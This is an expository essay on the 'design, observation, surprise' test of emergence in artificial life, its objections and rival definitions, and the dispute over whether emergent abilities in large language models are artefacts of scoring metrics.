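# The "design, observation, surprise" test of emergence and emergent AI abilities

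## The three conditions of the test and the cases it was tried on

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test for when a researcher may call an artificial system's behaviour "emergent". Its three conditions are design, observation and surprise. Roughly, the test is met when someone who knows exactly how the system's parts work watches it run and still finds it hard to see how those parts produce its behaviour.

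The three researchers who proposed the test wrote for their colleagues in artificial life. *Artificial life* (2003), by the philosopher Mark Bedau, describes the field as trying to understand the general properties of living systems by synthesising lifelike behaviour in software, hardware and biochemicals. Researchers write rules for populations of simulated creatures, or build small robots, then set them going and watch. A typical paper describes a model, how it was built, and what the researchers saw when they ran it.

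They often called what they saw emergent. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, an anthology of philosophical and scientific papers, apply the word to phenomena that depend on something more basic but are in some way autonomous from it. One of their examples is a traffic jam, which forms from the movements of individual cars when the road is crowded enough. They also report that philosophers and scientists still dispute how to define emergence, and even whether any genuine examples exist. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, found no consensus either, fourteen years after helping to devise the test.

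Artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted the word. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and passes on the result. Training adjusts those weights automatically, usually using many examples, until the network's outputs are good enough. A language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether abilities found only in the larger models should be called emergent.

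### A label in place of an explanation

Ronald and colleagues observe that programmers in different fields treat unexpected behaviour differently. When a bank's accounting program does something nobody intended, the programmer treats it as a fault and debugs it. A programmer who sees unintended behaviour in a society of simulated creatures may instead report it as emergent, without looking for the cause.

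Ronald and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who complained in 1998 that people invoke emergence "in an almost mystical sense". Arkin granted that robots often surprise their designers, but asked whether the surprise comes from anything more than a poor analysis of the building blocks and their coordination. Ronald and colleagues feared that loose use would devalue the word and discredit the work behind it. They wanted a common standard for applying the label, which Ronald and Sipper (2001) later nicknamed an "emergence tag gun" in *Surprise versus unsurprise*.

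Ronald and colleagues proposed a test for emergence instead of trying to say what emergence is. They followed Alan Turing, who in 1950 had similar trouble with the word "intelligence" and avoided it by proposing a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner. A machine passes if the person cannot tell it from a human being. Ronald and colleagues call this an "operant" definition, meaning one that gives people a procedure for applying a word without settling what the thing is. They acknowledge that Turing gave up rigour to get it, and that they are doing the same.

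The emergence test resembles the Turing test more in spirit than in structure. Both depend on a person failing to do something, but Turing's interrogator doesn't know who or what is answering, while the observer in the emergence test knows completely how the system is built. The observer's failure to explain the system's behavior is interesting only because of that knowledge.

### Design, observation, surprise

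The test assumes two scientists, a designer and an observer, who may be the same person. A system displays emergent behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. **Design.** The designer has built the system by specifying, in a language L1, the local and elementary interactions between its components.
2. **Observation.** The observer knows this design in full, but uses a language L2 to describe the behaviour and properties that the system as a whole shows while it runs.
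3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour observed in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

"Language" here means little more than a vocabulary. The design language, L1, describes the parts and what each does to its neighbours. The observation language, L2, describes what an onlooker sees the whole system do. In a simulation of birds, L1 might include terms for headings and distances to nearby birds, and L2 might include the phrase "the flock splits in two".

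The second condition excludes surprise that comes from not knowing the system's rules. If a visitor to the laboratory who has never read the program is surprised by its behavior, that is not evidence of emergence, since ignorance of the rules would explain the surprise. The observer whose surprise counts is the one who knows the rules best, often the designer.

The third condition makes two requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. There must be two languages, and the observer must have trouble getting from one to the other, which Ronald and colleagues describe as bridging the L1–L2 gap. They concede that human beings are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", so momentary surprise is not enough. The test depends on how quickly the surprise fades once the observer thinks about how the design could produce the behaviour. They compare this to Turing's test,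 in which a chatty terminal may pass for intelligent at first but fail once the tester has thought about the conversation. This also partly answers Arkin. If a little more analysis removes the surprise, then the surprise came only from a lack of analysis, and the behaviour should not be called emergent.

They do not say how much thought, in hours or pages of working, the surprise must survive. In a longer article of the same year, *Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence*, they suggest two ways to make a verdict more credible. A jury of suitably qualified observers could replace the single judge, much as Turing had thought of using several interrogators and compiling statistics. Researchers could also write down what they expect before they run the system. They used neither method on their own examples, so every verdict reported below is their own assertion, as observers, that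 they were or were not surprised. A note to the article's reprint in Bedau and Humphreys records that Capcarrère, one of the three, does not disown the work but has explicitly distanced himself from its content.

### Why only artificial systems

The first condition requires a designer, so the test applies only to things that people have made. Ronald and colleagues take this limit from Herbert Simon, who argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that artificial things call for different treatment from natural ones. They also have a practical reason for it. People build artificial systems in order to look at them, so there is always an observer.

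The restriction is more useful than they claim. Nobody wrote the rules that real ants follow, so a biologist has to infer them from watching ants. If the colony then does something baffling, the biologist cannot tell whether the L1–L2 gap is wide or the inferred L1 is wrong. An observer can read a program's rules directly, which removes that doubt.

The journal article breaks its own restriction in one of its eight cases, the theory in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* that a mind arises from many mindless processes. L1 is the language of these processes, and L2 is ordinary talk about intelligent behaviour. The article calls mind emergent "par excellence" because the observer always marvels at it. But it also calls the processes "putative". No designer assembled a mind from them, and no observer is fully aware of the design. Neither of the first two conditions holds, so the verdict is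 better read as a tribute to Minsky than as a result of the test.

### Nests, a highway and a flock

The conference paper applies the test to four systems, all from other people's published work. One is a simulated wasp colony by Guy Theraulaz and Eric Bonabeau, in which each wasp moves on a three-dimensional grid and places bricks. A wasp chooses its action by looking up the arrangement of bricks immediately around it in a fixed table. These local rules are L1, and L2 is the large-scale geometry used to describe a nest's architecture. The observer knows the table but still marvels at the nests' sophistication and their resemblance to real ones, so the paper classes the system as emergent. Only the nests' sophistication bears on the test as stated, though, because a resemblance to nature may be delightful without being hard to explain.

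Langton's ant is a cleaner case, because the whole of L1 fits in a few lines. The ant stands on the central cell of a grid of black and white cells, facing in some direction, and repeats one routine:

- It moves one cell forward and looks at the colour of the cell it lands on.
- If the cell is white, it paints it black and turns 90 degrees to the right.
- If the cell is black, it paints it white and turns 90 degrees to the left.

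If the grid starts all white and the ant faces north, the ant first moves one cell north, paints that cell black and turns right to face east. It does the same moving east, then south, then west. The fourth move returns it to its starting cell, which it paints black before turning north. The four black cells now form a two-by-two square. On the fifth move the ant lands on a black cell for the first time, paints it white and turns left, so its next move takes it out of the square.

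Anyone can continue this process by hand, and for a long time there is no hint of what will follow. Over tens of thousands of moves, an observer sees the ant begin to build what researchers call a highway, a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. L2 is the language used to describe such patterns, which span thousands of cells. The rules have no term for a strip, a width or a destination. Ronald and colleagues find emergence here, and it is hard to attribute their surprise to a design too large to keep in mind, since a child could memorise the rules.

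The journal article reaches the same conclusion about the Game of Life, another grid of black and white cells. Each cell changes colour according to the cells around it, and the observer sees travelling shapes such as gliders, spaceships and puffer trains. The article also lists some known reasons why a short L1 can be hard to connect with its L2. One is computational undecidability, which the Game of Life exhibits, meaning that no general procedure can determine in advance what every starting pattern will eventually do. Another is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. The third is self-organisation. At least the first two are properties of the system that would trouble any observer, however clever, so surprise does not depend only on the observer.

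The flock is a less secure example of emergence. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds that follow three rules. Each bird steers to avoid crowding nearby birds, steers towards their average heading, and steers towards their average position. These rules are L1. The L2 description is that the flock meets an obstacle, parts smoothly, flows around it and joins up again. Ronald and colleagues count this as a clear case of emergence when it first appeared. They think one could maintain that by 1999 it no longer passed, even though the program had not changed, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that the surprise had gone. They accept that a diagnosis therefore depends on the sophistication of the observer, although a critic might well count this against the test.

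### The wall-following robot

The fourth system is a mobile robot that follows walls, and it is the only one of the four that the paper classifies outright as not emergent. Its L1 description consists of two simple behaviours that run at the same time, obstacle avoidance and wall seeking, and its L2 description is that the robot follows the wall.

Luc Steels, whose example this is, had called wall following emergent. He defined a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires new categories that are not needed to describe what the underlying behaviour systems do on their own. Wall following meets this definition because describing it requires the idea of keeping an equal distance from the wall, and the robot neither senses that distance as such nor uses it in either of its two controlling behaviours.

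Ronald and colleagues agree that there are two languages here, but they deny that there is any surprise. Wall seeking turns the robot back when it strays from the wall, and obstacle avoidance turns it away when it comes too close. With those two corrections, a robot that keeps driving forward will follow the wall. An observer who knows the two behaviours can deduce this without running the robot, so the gap between L1 and L2 exists but is small.

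So two distinct languages are not enough for emergence, and an example in Ronald and Sipper's *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000) shows why the three authors would want a further condition. A civil engineer is working on a motel. The client talks about the number of rooms, the location and the cost, while the engineer's plans show wings, corridors, ducts and prefabricated units. Much of the work is going back and forth between the two vocabularies, and if all goes well nobody is surprised. A test based only on the two languages would still count the motel as emergent. Steels's definition avoids this result because it was meant for robots with several behaviours.

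The disagreement is about what the label is for. Anyone can apply Steels's criterion by comparing a description of the behaviour with the contents of the program, and the answer is the same whoever does it. Ronald and colleagues give up that advantage, as the flock example shows. But their label marks the places where explanation has become difficult, which is what they wanted when they complained about the word.

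The journal article also separates emergent from non-emergent cases within a single family of machines, the vehicles that Valentino Braitenberg described in 1984. L1 covers their sensors, motors and computing devices, while in L2 Braitenberg playfully spoke of fear, aggression and love. The article classes vehicles 1 and 2 as non-emergent, because an observer can readily work out what they will do, and vehicles 3 to 14 as emergent.

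### The puzzle that prompted the test

The authors say the last of the eight cases started their inquiry. It concerns cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once. Each cell follows the same rule and uses information only from its near neighbours. The task, known as density classification, is to determine whether a row of 0s and 1s contains more 0s or more 1s. This is difficult for a cellular automaton because the majority depends on the whole row, and each cell has access to only a small part of it.

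In the original form of the problem, the row is closed into a ring, and every cell must end up as whichever digit was in the majority at the start. Mathematicians have proved that no rule does this perfectly, though researchers have found good approximate rules, some by hand and some by artificial evolution. In 1996 Capcarrère, Sipper and Marco Tomassini changed how the answer is read and found a perfect rule. Their ring settles into alternating 0s and 1s, broken by blocks of two or more identical cells, and those blocks contain the majority digit.

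In *A Simple Cellular Automaton that Solves the Density and Ordering Problems* (1998), Sipper, Capcarrère and Ronald cut the ring open, fixed its two ends, and found another perfect rule, which moves all the 0s to the left and all the 1s to the right in at most N − 1 steps for a row of N cells. For example, the row 1011001 becomes 0001111. When N is odd, the middle cell then holds the majority digit, in this case 1.

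The new rule broke none of the conventions for cellular automata, but its inventors felt uneasy, as though they had cheated. The journal article attributes this unease to a picture that makes the rule easy to understand. The row is like a transparent tube, with tennis balls for the 1s and gaps for the 0s. When the tube is stood on end, the balls roll to the bottom, and a glance at the middle shows whether they fill more than half of it. An observer who has this picture is no longer surprised. The other two solutions offer no such shortcut and remain puzzling. The authors therefore judge them emergent and the sorting rule non-emergent, though they insist that the sorting rule is a bona fide solution.

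This comparison is better controlled than the robot example. All three solutions have the same kind of L1, local rules for cells, and the same kind of L2, global patterns that answer a question about density, so the difference in verdict must come from the surprise. The comparison also separates emergence from merit, since the non-emergent rule classifies every row correctly and one of the emergent solutions does not. In a footnote, the authors add that the proofs are complex for the two solutions that surprised them and simple for the one that did not. A second observer could check this difference by comparing the lengths of the proofs.

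## Surprise as a condition: objections and replies

The length of a proof is the same for everyone who measures it, but surprise differs from one person to the next. For Stepney, Polack and Turner (2006), in *Engineering Emergence*, that disqualifies it: a scientific property, they say, cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Emergence is a property of the system.
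2. An observer's surprise can change while the system stays the same.
3. So surprise cannot be part of what makes the system's behaviour emergent.

Stepney and colleagues argue that if surprise were a condition of emergence, gliders in the Game of Life would be emergent only the first time we saw them, and not even then if someone had told us about them beforehand. In the game, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell survives if two or three were. A glider consists of five live cells. At each step two of them die and two others come alive, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only switch on and off, but an observer sees something move across the grid.

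They cite the computer scientist Russ Abbott, who wrote that an observer's surprise "should have nothing to do with" how we understand a phenomenon of nature, and the philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote that emergence does not depend on "the vagaries of individual expectations". Abbott's point applies here even though he was writing about nature and the emergence test covers only artificial systems, because the program produces the same glider whoever is watching.

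They also had an engineering reason for wanting to drop surprise as a condition. They were studying how to design swarms of microscopic robots, such as artificial platelets that would gather into a clot and stop bleeding. Anyone who has to show that such a swarm is safe can hardly aim for emergent behaviour if it is surprising by definition.

Stepney and colleagues keep the two languages, which they credit to Ronald and colleagues. They require the high-level language to use concepts that the low-level one lacks, and suggest grading emergence by how much the two differ. They count a computer's memory as an emergent property of its logic gates, and the running of any program as an emergent property of the flow of electrons. That would include the bank's accounting program, even when it works perfectly. Whether something counts as emergent no longer depends on who is observing, but the label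 also no longer singles out behaviour that people have trouble explaining.

### Emergent to whom?

Ronald and colleagues had in effect replied in advance, by denying that emergence belongs to the system alone. Without an observer, they wrote, the issue of emergence would not arise. On this view, "emergent" is rather like "difficult" applied to an exam question. A question can be difficult for one class and easy for the next, and nobody concludes that difficulty is unreal. Something judged emergent can therefore stop counting as emergent later, as they allowed in the case of the flock.

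The label is also useful for marking behavior that still needs explaining. Sipper later urged researchers who evolve computer programs to study the causes of emergence. If they succeeded, cases would lose the label under his own test as they were explained. That would be odd if the label described a property of the system, but it makes sense for a list of things still to be explained.

The drawback is that "the ant's highway is emergent" is incomplete until we specify who the observer is, what they know, and when. Ronald and colleagues rarely do so. They don't identify the observer in their verdicts, and they give dates only for the flock. Two laboratories could also reach opposite verdicts on the same program and both be right, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for a certification mark that the whole field would respect.

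*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) defends observer-dependence, though more modestly than it first appears. Vega and Nowzari describe six evenly spaced agents circling at the same speed. The agents might be parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, and then nothing has emerged. They might be separate objects carried round by outside forces, which Vega and Nowzari count as emergence only in a nominal sense. Or they might be robots, each of which turns one way when it detects another robot ahead and the other way when it doesn't. Vega and Nowzari classify this as weak emergence because the robots respond to one another. Two observers watching the same motion at the same moment can therefore disagree about whether anything emerged.

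But these observers disagree because they don't know how the system works. If they could open up the robots, most of the dispute should end on Vega and Nowzari's own definitions. The observers in the emergence test have already read the design and may still disagree. That is a much stronger kind of observer-dependence, and the circling agents are little evidence for it.

### Surprise and the failure to explain

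The third condition conflates non-obviousness with surprise. It requires the link from L1 to L2 to be non-obvious to the observer, "who therefore experiences surprise", but surprise does not always follow. Someone who has watched Langton's ant build its highway a hundred times will not be surprised the next time, yet may still have no idea why the rules produce it. Someone else may know both of the wall-following robot's simple behaviours, fail to put them together, and be surprised when the robot follows the wall.

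Ronald and colleagues' remarks on evanescent surprise suggest that explanation is what counts. They ask how much effort the observer needs to get from the design to the behaviour, and Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeated the passage two years later, so it was deliberate. By that standard, the highway remains emergent for the bored observer, and wall following stops being emergent once the startled one has thought it through.

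Ronald and colleagues apply a different standard when they reconsider the flock. They were ready to withdraw the label of emergence because the technique had become common. That shows that people had got used to simulated flocks, but withdrawing the label required evidence that people could explain how three steering rules make a flock part around an obstacle and close up again. Perhaps programmers who had built many flocks had come to understand this, and the remark about the observer's sophistication may mean that, but Ronald and colleagues don't say so.

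I would not put this down to carelessness alone.

According to Ronald and colleagues, the surprise condition includes "both the deliberation and the emotion" in human judgement, so they meant it to cover feeling as well as understanding. Still, the explanatory reading makes the better test, and it partly answers the glider objection. Seeing a glider for the second time explains nothing, so it cannot by itself make the glider lose its label. Working through the four steps by hand can, and it takes a few minutes. The objection still applies in a narrower form, because explanations also improve while the system stays the same.

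### Writing the expectations down

Ronald and colleagues sketch a variant of the test that would make surprise less private. It draws on Peter Cariani, who described emergence relative to a model as a physical system's behaviour deviating from an observer's model of it. They say that anyone who holds this view would want to document their expectations before diagnosing emergence and giving up on explanation. The test would then become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise".

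For Langton's ant, the observer would read the rules and write a dated prediction, such as "the ant will go on making an irregular blot". Someone would then run the program and compare the result with the prediction. Surprise would be a mismatch between the two, which a third person could check, and the observer could not claim afterwards to have predicted the highway.

The variant is less helpful in separating being surprised by a behavior from being unable to explain it. An observer who has already seen the ant's highway will predict it correctly from memory, even without understanding why it forms. A careless observer will mispredict the wall-following robot, even though there is hardly any gap between its design and its behavior. Asking observers to write out their reasoning along with their predictions would expose both problems. The length of the run also matters, because stopping the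 ant after a few hundred moves, before the highway appears, would confirm a prediction of an irregular blot.

### Derivable only by simulation

Two years before the test appeared, Bedau (1997) proposed a definition of emergence in *Weak Emergence* that needs no observer. In a system whose parts follow a rule D, a large-scale state P is weakly emergent if one can derive it from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D step by step and seeing whether P occurs. If the system is closed and deterministic, the only external condition is its starting arrangement.

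Bedau insists that the condition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to go through the steps. His later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* classes the idea as an "objectivist" approach to emergence.

A lone glider doesn't qualify, because simulating four steps by hand is enough to predict everything it will do afterwards. After four million steps, for example, it will have moved a million cells along its diagonal. The appearance of a glider from a random start usually does qualify. Bedau suggests making this precise by asking whether, within 100 steps, the grid produces a glider that lasts at least 12 steps. In general, the only way to find out is to run the game. In one of his two random starts, a glider was emerging by step 26, while the other had produced none by step 115. His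 other example is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that keeps changing and throwing off debris until it stabilizes after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew, the only way to discover this was to run it.

Bedau and Stepney et al. both use gliders and reject surprise as the criterion, but they disagree about whether a single glider is emergent. The flock's parting around an obstacle is probably weakly emergent, if no shortcut predicts it from the birds' starting positions, and in that case it was as emergent in 1999 as in 1987. The sorting rule for cellular automata does not produce weak emergence, because anyone who counts the 1s knows the final row without running the rule. It also fails the emergence test.

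Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to derive his glider and R pentomino results, and he relies on empirical support instead. In practice, then, a verdict of weak emergence often rests on nobody having found a shortcut yet, so it depends on what people know at the time, as a verdict based on surprise does. If someone later finds a shortcut, the old verdict was always false on Bedau's view, whereas under the emergence test it was true for the observers of its time.

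Some philosophers doubt that the definition is independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that weak emergence can only concern our knowledge, because the definition depends on what one can't derive. Bedau gives a fair answer in the 1997 paper, that whether a derivation exists is a mathematical fact even if nobody can establish it. The definition's breadth is more awkward. Bedau accepts that a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". Researchers would still have to decide which cases deserve attention, and Ronald and colleagues wanted the label to mark those cases.

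### Patterns that do something

Both sides of the dispute quote the physicist James Crutchfield. Ronald and colleagues quote him asking "for whom has the emergence occurred?" and saying that newness is in the eye of an observer. Stepney and colleagues quote him on patterns whose newness doesn't depend on an outside observer. The quotations are compatible, because Crutchfield distinguished between patterns that an outsider picks out and what he called intrinsic emergence, in which "the system itself capitalizes on patterns that appear".

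In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray illustrate intrinsic emergence with the Minority Game, a simple model of an economy in which agents make decisions but cannot communicate. If the agents detect a regularity in the overall outcome, they can use it to choose their next move, and their choices then alter the regularity. The regularity affects the agents' behavior whether or not a researcher notices it.

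By this standard a glider crossing an empty grid is not emergent, because nothing else on the grid uses it. Gliders do have a function when they carry signals between logic gates built from other Life patterns, although a person had to arrange the gates. Boschetti and Gray count the motion of a flock as intrinsic emergence, but this is doubtful for Reynolds's simulated birds, because each bird steers by its neighbours and none of the three rules refers to the flock as a whole. The standard also depends on what it means for a system to use a pattern. Stepney and colleagues write that the system "somehow notices and uses" it, which does not specify how.

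Boschetti and Gray add a more demanding category, causal emergence, which requires structures that people can control directly without manipulating the parts. For example, we can ask a friend to play music without instructing the friend's cells. They think nobody can control a glider this way, because changing its course means intervening in the grid cells or their rules. They are less sure about the flock. It goes round an obstacle placed in its way, which looks like direct control of the flock, but the birds may only be following their existing rules.

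Unable to settle this, they ask instead whether the system looks as if it has causal power of its own. In their Turing test, a human judge tries to tell a computer program from another process that has such power. If the judge can't, we should conclude that the program displays causal emergence. They don't mean anyone to carry the test out, and they conjecture that no computer simulation can produce causal emergence. As mild support, they cite the slow progress of chatbots in an annual Turing-test contest, but today's language models have made that evidence outdated. Their account starts with control over the system but ends up relying on a judge's impression of it. Unlike the observer in the emergence test, this judge need not know the design.

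### Fixing the observer

Another way to handle dependence on the observer is to state the frame of reference in advance. In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2021) defines emergence as information that is present at one scale and absent at another. For example, a glider exists at the scale of many cells and several steps, and no single cell contains it. He calls emergence "partially subjective" because it depends on the observer's frame of reference, but thinks people can be objective once they agree on the frame. He would rather ask when it is useful to call something emergent than whether it really is.

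Gershenson also offers a measure. For a sequence of symbols drawn from an alphabet of n, where symbol i has probability pᵢ,

E = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

E is Claude Shannon's measure of information, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the same symbol always appears and 1 when all symbols are equally likely. A string of 0s and 1s in which nine symbols in ten are 1s scores about 0.47. E brings back a kind of surprise, since it is high when the next symbol is hard to predict. Two people who use the same probabilities will get the same number, regardless of how surprised they feel. But a run of fair coin tosses gets the top score, and few people would call that a model case of emergence. Gershenson accepts that extreme emergence in this sense is chaos. He thinks a flock is a good example of emergence because it combines new information with order.

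Others have replaced the human observer with a formal one. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, define emergence in terms of detection and complexity, with an explicit role for the observer. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, treat the observer as a formal system with its own knowledge. They distinguish emergence relative to such an observer from a kind in which the emergent information grows without bound, so that differences between observers stop mattering in the limit. This second kind may answer the charge of subjectivity for some idealised systems, but it is little help to a researcher deciding what to call the result of one finite run.

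The physicist Ross McKenzie (2026), in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science*, returns to novelty as the criterion, so that a property is emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. He discusses surprise under unpredictability, which he lists among the subjective characteristics of emergence, and notes that what surprises one person may not surprise another. Theorists did not predict superconductivity, for example, and explained it only after experimenters had found it. By McKenzie's definition, it is as emergent now as it was before the explanation. If the emergence test applied to natural materials, superconductivity would no longer count as emergent for any physicist to whom the theory had made the link between the parts and the whole obvious.

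## Emergent abilities of language models and the dispute over metrics

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. This definition, which language-model researchers use, mentions neither an observer nor surprise. But someone has to score a model's answers to decide whether it has an ability, and researchers dispute how far the choice of metric produces the apparent emergence.

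### Scale, loss and metrics

Scale is the size of a model or its training run, measured in parameters (the network's adjustable weights), training data or computation. The GPT-3 models, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

At each point in its training text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that point is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. The average loss over a large body of text falls so regularly with scale that researchers have fitted formulas to it, known as scaling laws. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe these as power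 laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. A developer who increases parameters, data and computation in the right proportions can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. To test whether a model can add, researchers give it sums and score its outputs with a rule called a metric. One metric, exact string match, gives 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Such scores may not change smoothly even if the average loss does, because each task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

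### Abilities that appeared with size

Three-digit addition became the standard example of an emergent ability. Researchers showed GPT-3 models of different sizes a few worked sums and then asked them a new one, such as 556 plus 497. No model with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered even 1% of the new sums correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 8% correctly, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

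Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in many published results. BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of over 200 tasks, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. One example pairs an outfitter who supplies a safari with one who sells boots to a man going on a walking holiday. The expected answer is "no", which many people might get wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion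 parameters, using about eight times GPT-3's computation and none of the major architectural changes they had suggested. A lack of progress as models get larger is therefore weak evidence that still larger models will fail.

These results date from 2022, and the models have long since been surpassed. Even then, the thresholds varied between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, and they suggest better training data as one possible reason. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on simple addition, and all three got at least 98.5% right. The old thresholds therefore applied to particular model families and training methods, and were not the minimum size needed for addition.

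### What Wei and colleagues conceded

Wei and colleagues themselves recognized the problem with metrics. They wrote that exact matching of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A model that gets steadily better at each step of a calculation still scores zero until it gets every step right.

They argued that this explanation is incomplete because it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance. Jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to match. When they used partial-credit metrics to rescore three tasks that require written answers, the jumps remained.

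*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss fell with scale even among models that scored no better than chance, so the small models were improving in a way that the scores did not measure. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), had found the same for arithmetic and for questions about who the first and second presidents of the United States were. On the president questions, the loss fell smoothly with scale, although the answers changed more unevenly. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest could tell the first president from the second.

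However, a model's loss on the correct answer can fall without the model getting better at the task. On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the wrong answers fell too. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which lowered the average loss on right and wrong answers alike. The two losses separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially.

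### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the concession about metrics into the main explanation. They took emergent abilities to have two defining properties:

- **Sharpness.** The ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once.
- **Unpredictability.** Nobody can tell in advance at what scale this will happen.

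Their argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly, since p = exp(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability of about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For answers of five tokens, the results are as follows:

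| Probability that each token is right (p) | Accuracy on whole answers (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising p by 0.01 always removes 0.05 expected errors, but its effect on accuracy depends on the starting point. Each such increase adds, on average, about one percentage point between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, more than three and a half between 0.9 and 0.95, and hardly anything below 0.5. A model with p = 0.2 would answer about 3 questions in 10,000 correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it would very probably score zero and seem to lack the ability. If researchers have also tested only a few large models, the graph shows a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

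Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. If all five tokens were always right or wrong together, accuracy would equal p, and exact matching would not sharpen the curve. Real models presumably fall between this case and full independence. The formula for the expected number of wrong tokens does not require independence, but it ignores answers that are too long or too short.

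The other assumption is that p rises smoothly on the task. Scaling laws support this for the average over all text, but the average over the digits of sums may behave differently. The model therefore shows that the metric could produce a jump, but experiments are needed to determine whether it did in a particular case.

### Three tests of the explanation

The first test used the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in early 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this metric, scores improved much more gradually with model size.

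Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions so that they could measure very low accuracies. Every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This counts against the first half of Wei and colleagues' definition, because the smaller models had the ability to a slight degree. It is weaker evidence against unpredictability, because they checked that the pattern fitted models they could already query, which is easier than forecasting a larger model's score before anyone has run it.

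For the second test, they went back to BIG-Bench. Using Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases. These were exact string match and multiple choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would be stronger evidence alongside a figure for how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since popular metrics will appear often in any list.

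Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared under this metric, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but the improvement looked abrupt when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right. These experiments show that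 a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not how many of the published cases arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Objections to the rescoring

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute several of these tests in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 is 7,000 short of the correct sum, 9724, but its answer may need only one token corrected. For anyone who needs the right total, exact matching is the natural metric, and under it the ability did appear abruptly. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it does not undermine the claim that the models' underlying improvement was gradual.

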